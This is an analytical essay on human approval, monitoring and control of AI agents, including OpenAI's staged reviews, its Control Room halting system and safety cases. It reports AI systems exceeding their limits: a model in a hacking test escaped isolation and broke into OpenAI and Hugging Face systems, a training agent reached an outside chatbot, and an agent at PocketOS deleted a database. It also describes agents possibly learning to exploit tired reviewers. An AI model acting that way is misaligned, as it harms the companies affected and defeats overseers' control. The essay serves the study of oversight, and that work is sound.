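Some security practitioners want companies to rely much less on human approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that businesses will run thousands of agents. If 1,000 agents each asked for approval ten times a day and each answer took a minute, a company would need about 21 people working eight-hour days just to answer them. Few companies would pay for that, and the reviewers would probably not stay alert. Fixed rules can handle any number of requests at little extra cost.

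Mitchell and colleagues agree that constant prompts wear people down, but conclude that developers should design agents around the people who supervise them. Users now have to judge whether each step is safe while also wanting the agent to finish their task. Mitchell and colleagues would instead have actions approved by someone who does not benefit from them. They would also have agents finish a sensible unit of work before asking for review, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills.

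They also suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's. Citigroup's trader found the mistaken order similarly, by comparing a display with a figure already in mind. An engineer could write "one test database, nothing on the live system" before the agent starts, and software could then check each request against that statement. The statement would serve as a fixed rule for that one task.

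Mitchell and colleagues also describe how agents could adapt to inattentive reviewers, a danger that doesn't arise with ordinary gates such as fixed limits on share orders. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce more of it, making mistakes even harder for later reviewers to notice. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't measure it, but developers could look for it by comparing approvals with careful audits of the same actions.

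They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. An engineer could learn which requests deserve attention, particularly if the harness removes most of the others. Mitchell and colleagues have a better answer to those who think improved explanations will be enough, which is that explanations also take attention to read, and a persuasive wrong one can make matters worse.

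A third group wants both safeguards. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes, produced ten principles for managing agents. Under these principles, an agent would get only the permissions it needs, and people would be able to interrupt it, check its behaviour while it runs, and keep oversight of it. The contributors acknowledge that methods for some of the principles are much less developed than for others, especially when several agents work together. They also warn that AI companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI, which can make the supervision hard for people to understand and check.

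The law does little to settle the matter. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act suit agents badly because agents are designed to work largely without human involvement.

The practitioners are right about routine actions. Nobody needs to approve an agent reading a project file, and at PocketOS a properly limited credential would have been more reliable than any reviewer. Their case is weaker for actions that are rare, hard to undo and dependent on what someone wanted, such as deleting the last copy of a customer's data. These are few enough for a person to examine properly. Mitchell and colleagues would also reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement, so the two sides disagree more about whether the remaining reviewers can stay effective than about which actions to automate.

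### OpenAI's containment and review

OpenAI runs agents at a scale that makes it impossible for people to approve each action. It once had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, and during training its models take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes its safeguards. The company trains models to behave as intended (which it calls alignment), runs them in isolated environments, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do.

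According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), each new OpenAI model goes through three stages. Before it moves to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
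| Staff use | Employees use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

People review a model at the points where it gains access to more of the world. They make a few large decisions and can spend days on each. OpenAI also expects employees who use its coding agent to turn on an automatic reviewer, which refers potentially dangerous operations back to the employee.

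OpenAI tightened these requirements after an accident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, one of its models got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain very capable models, and it says it can't yet rely on alignment alone during research either.

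In a second incident, on 20 September, a fault in the network settings let an agent in training send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job was not stopped for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks. The monitoring caught a failure of isolation, which is the purpose of having different kinds of safeguard, but most of the delay in stopping the job came after a person had begun to investigate.

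OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, much faster than before. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. AI monitors examine the reasoning and actions of models in training, and can raise an alert or pause a job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software blocks the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

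The 35 seconds start only after a person decides to stop the job or a monitor triggers the stop. If most of the delay in September was spent investigating and deciding, a faster halt would not have shortened it much. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, so no person has to make the decision in the case where a delay is hardest to justify. People can investigate afterwards, and a false stop wastes only some computing time.

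Even an immediate order to halt could come too late for a single destructive action. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, about a quarter of the time that Control Room may take. A halt is useful when an agent does harm over minutes or hours, as at Citigroup, where slow selling helped. Limited permissions and isolation have to prevent destructive actions that finish in seconds.

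Control Room also blocks output if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. Many gates lack this safeguard, including the one in the handbook on coding agents that stopped enforcing anything when a program was missing. The drawback of this design is that a fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. In November the system covered all of that research, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for shutting down a model.

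Constantin (2026) reported in August, when OpenAI had also paused some of its training, that safety monitoring adds about 20% to the company's computing. That expense will put a company under pressure to monitor less, particularly after a long period without incidents. Monitoring also depends on the monitors being able to interpret the models' behaviour. OpenAI tests for this because a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat.

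One weakness of the staged reviews is who carries them out. An internal safety group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, but the July and September incidents both happened during research, when a model has been through the fewest tests. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, did publish their own investigations of the July accident. Robodebt showed how badly a review can go when reviewers rely on the agency under review for evidence, so outside access during research would be valuable.

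OpenAI also wants a written argument for safety before it continues a major training run. Industries such as aviation call this a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead, as Thiokol's engineers thought it should before the Challenger launch. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short.

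OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. New abilities can appear each time a model improves, so evidence about the last model may not apply to the next. By contrast, an engineer who tests a rubber seal at several temperatures can expect the next seal from the same factory to behave in much the same way.

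Some parts of a safety case are easier to test. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments. It could also regularly stage harmless breaches without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long they take to notice, decide what to do and stop the job.
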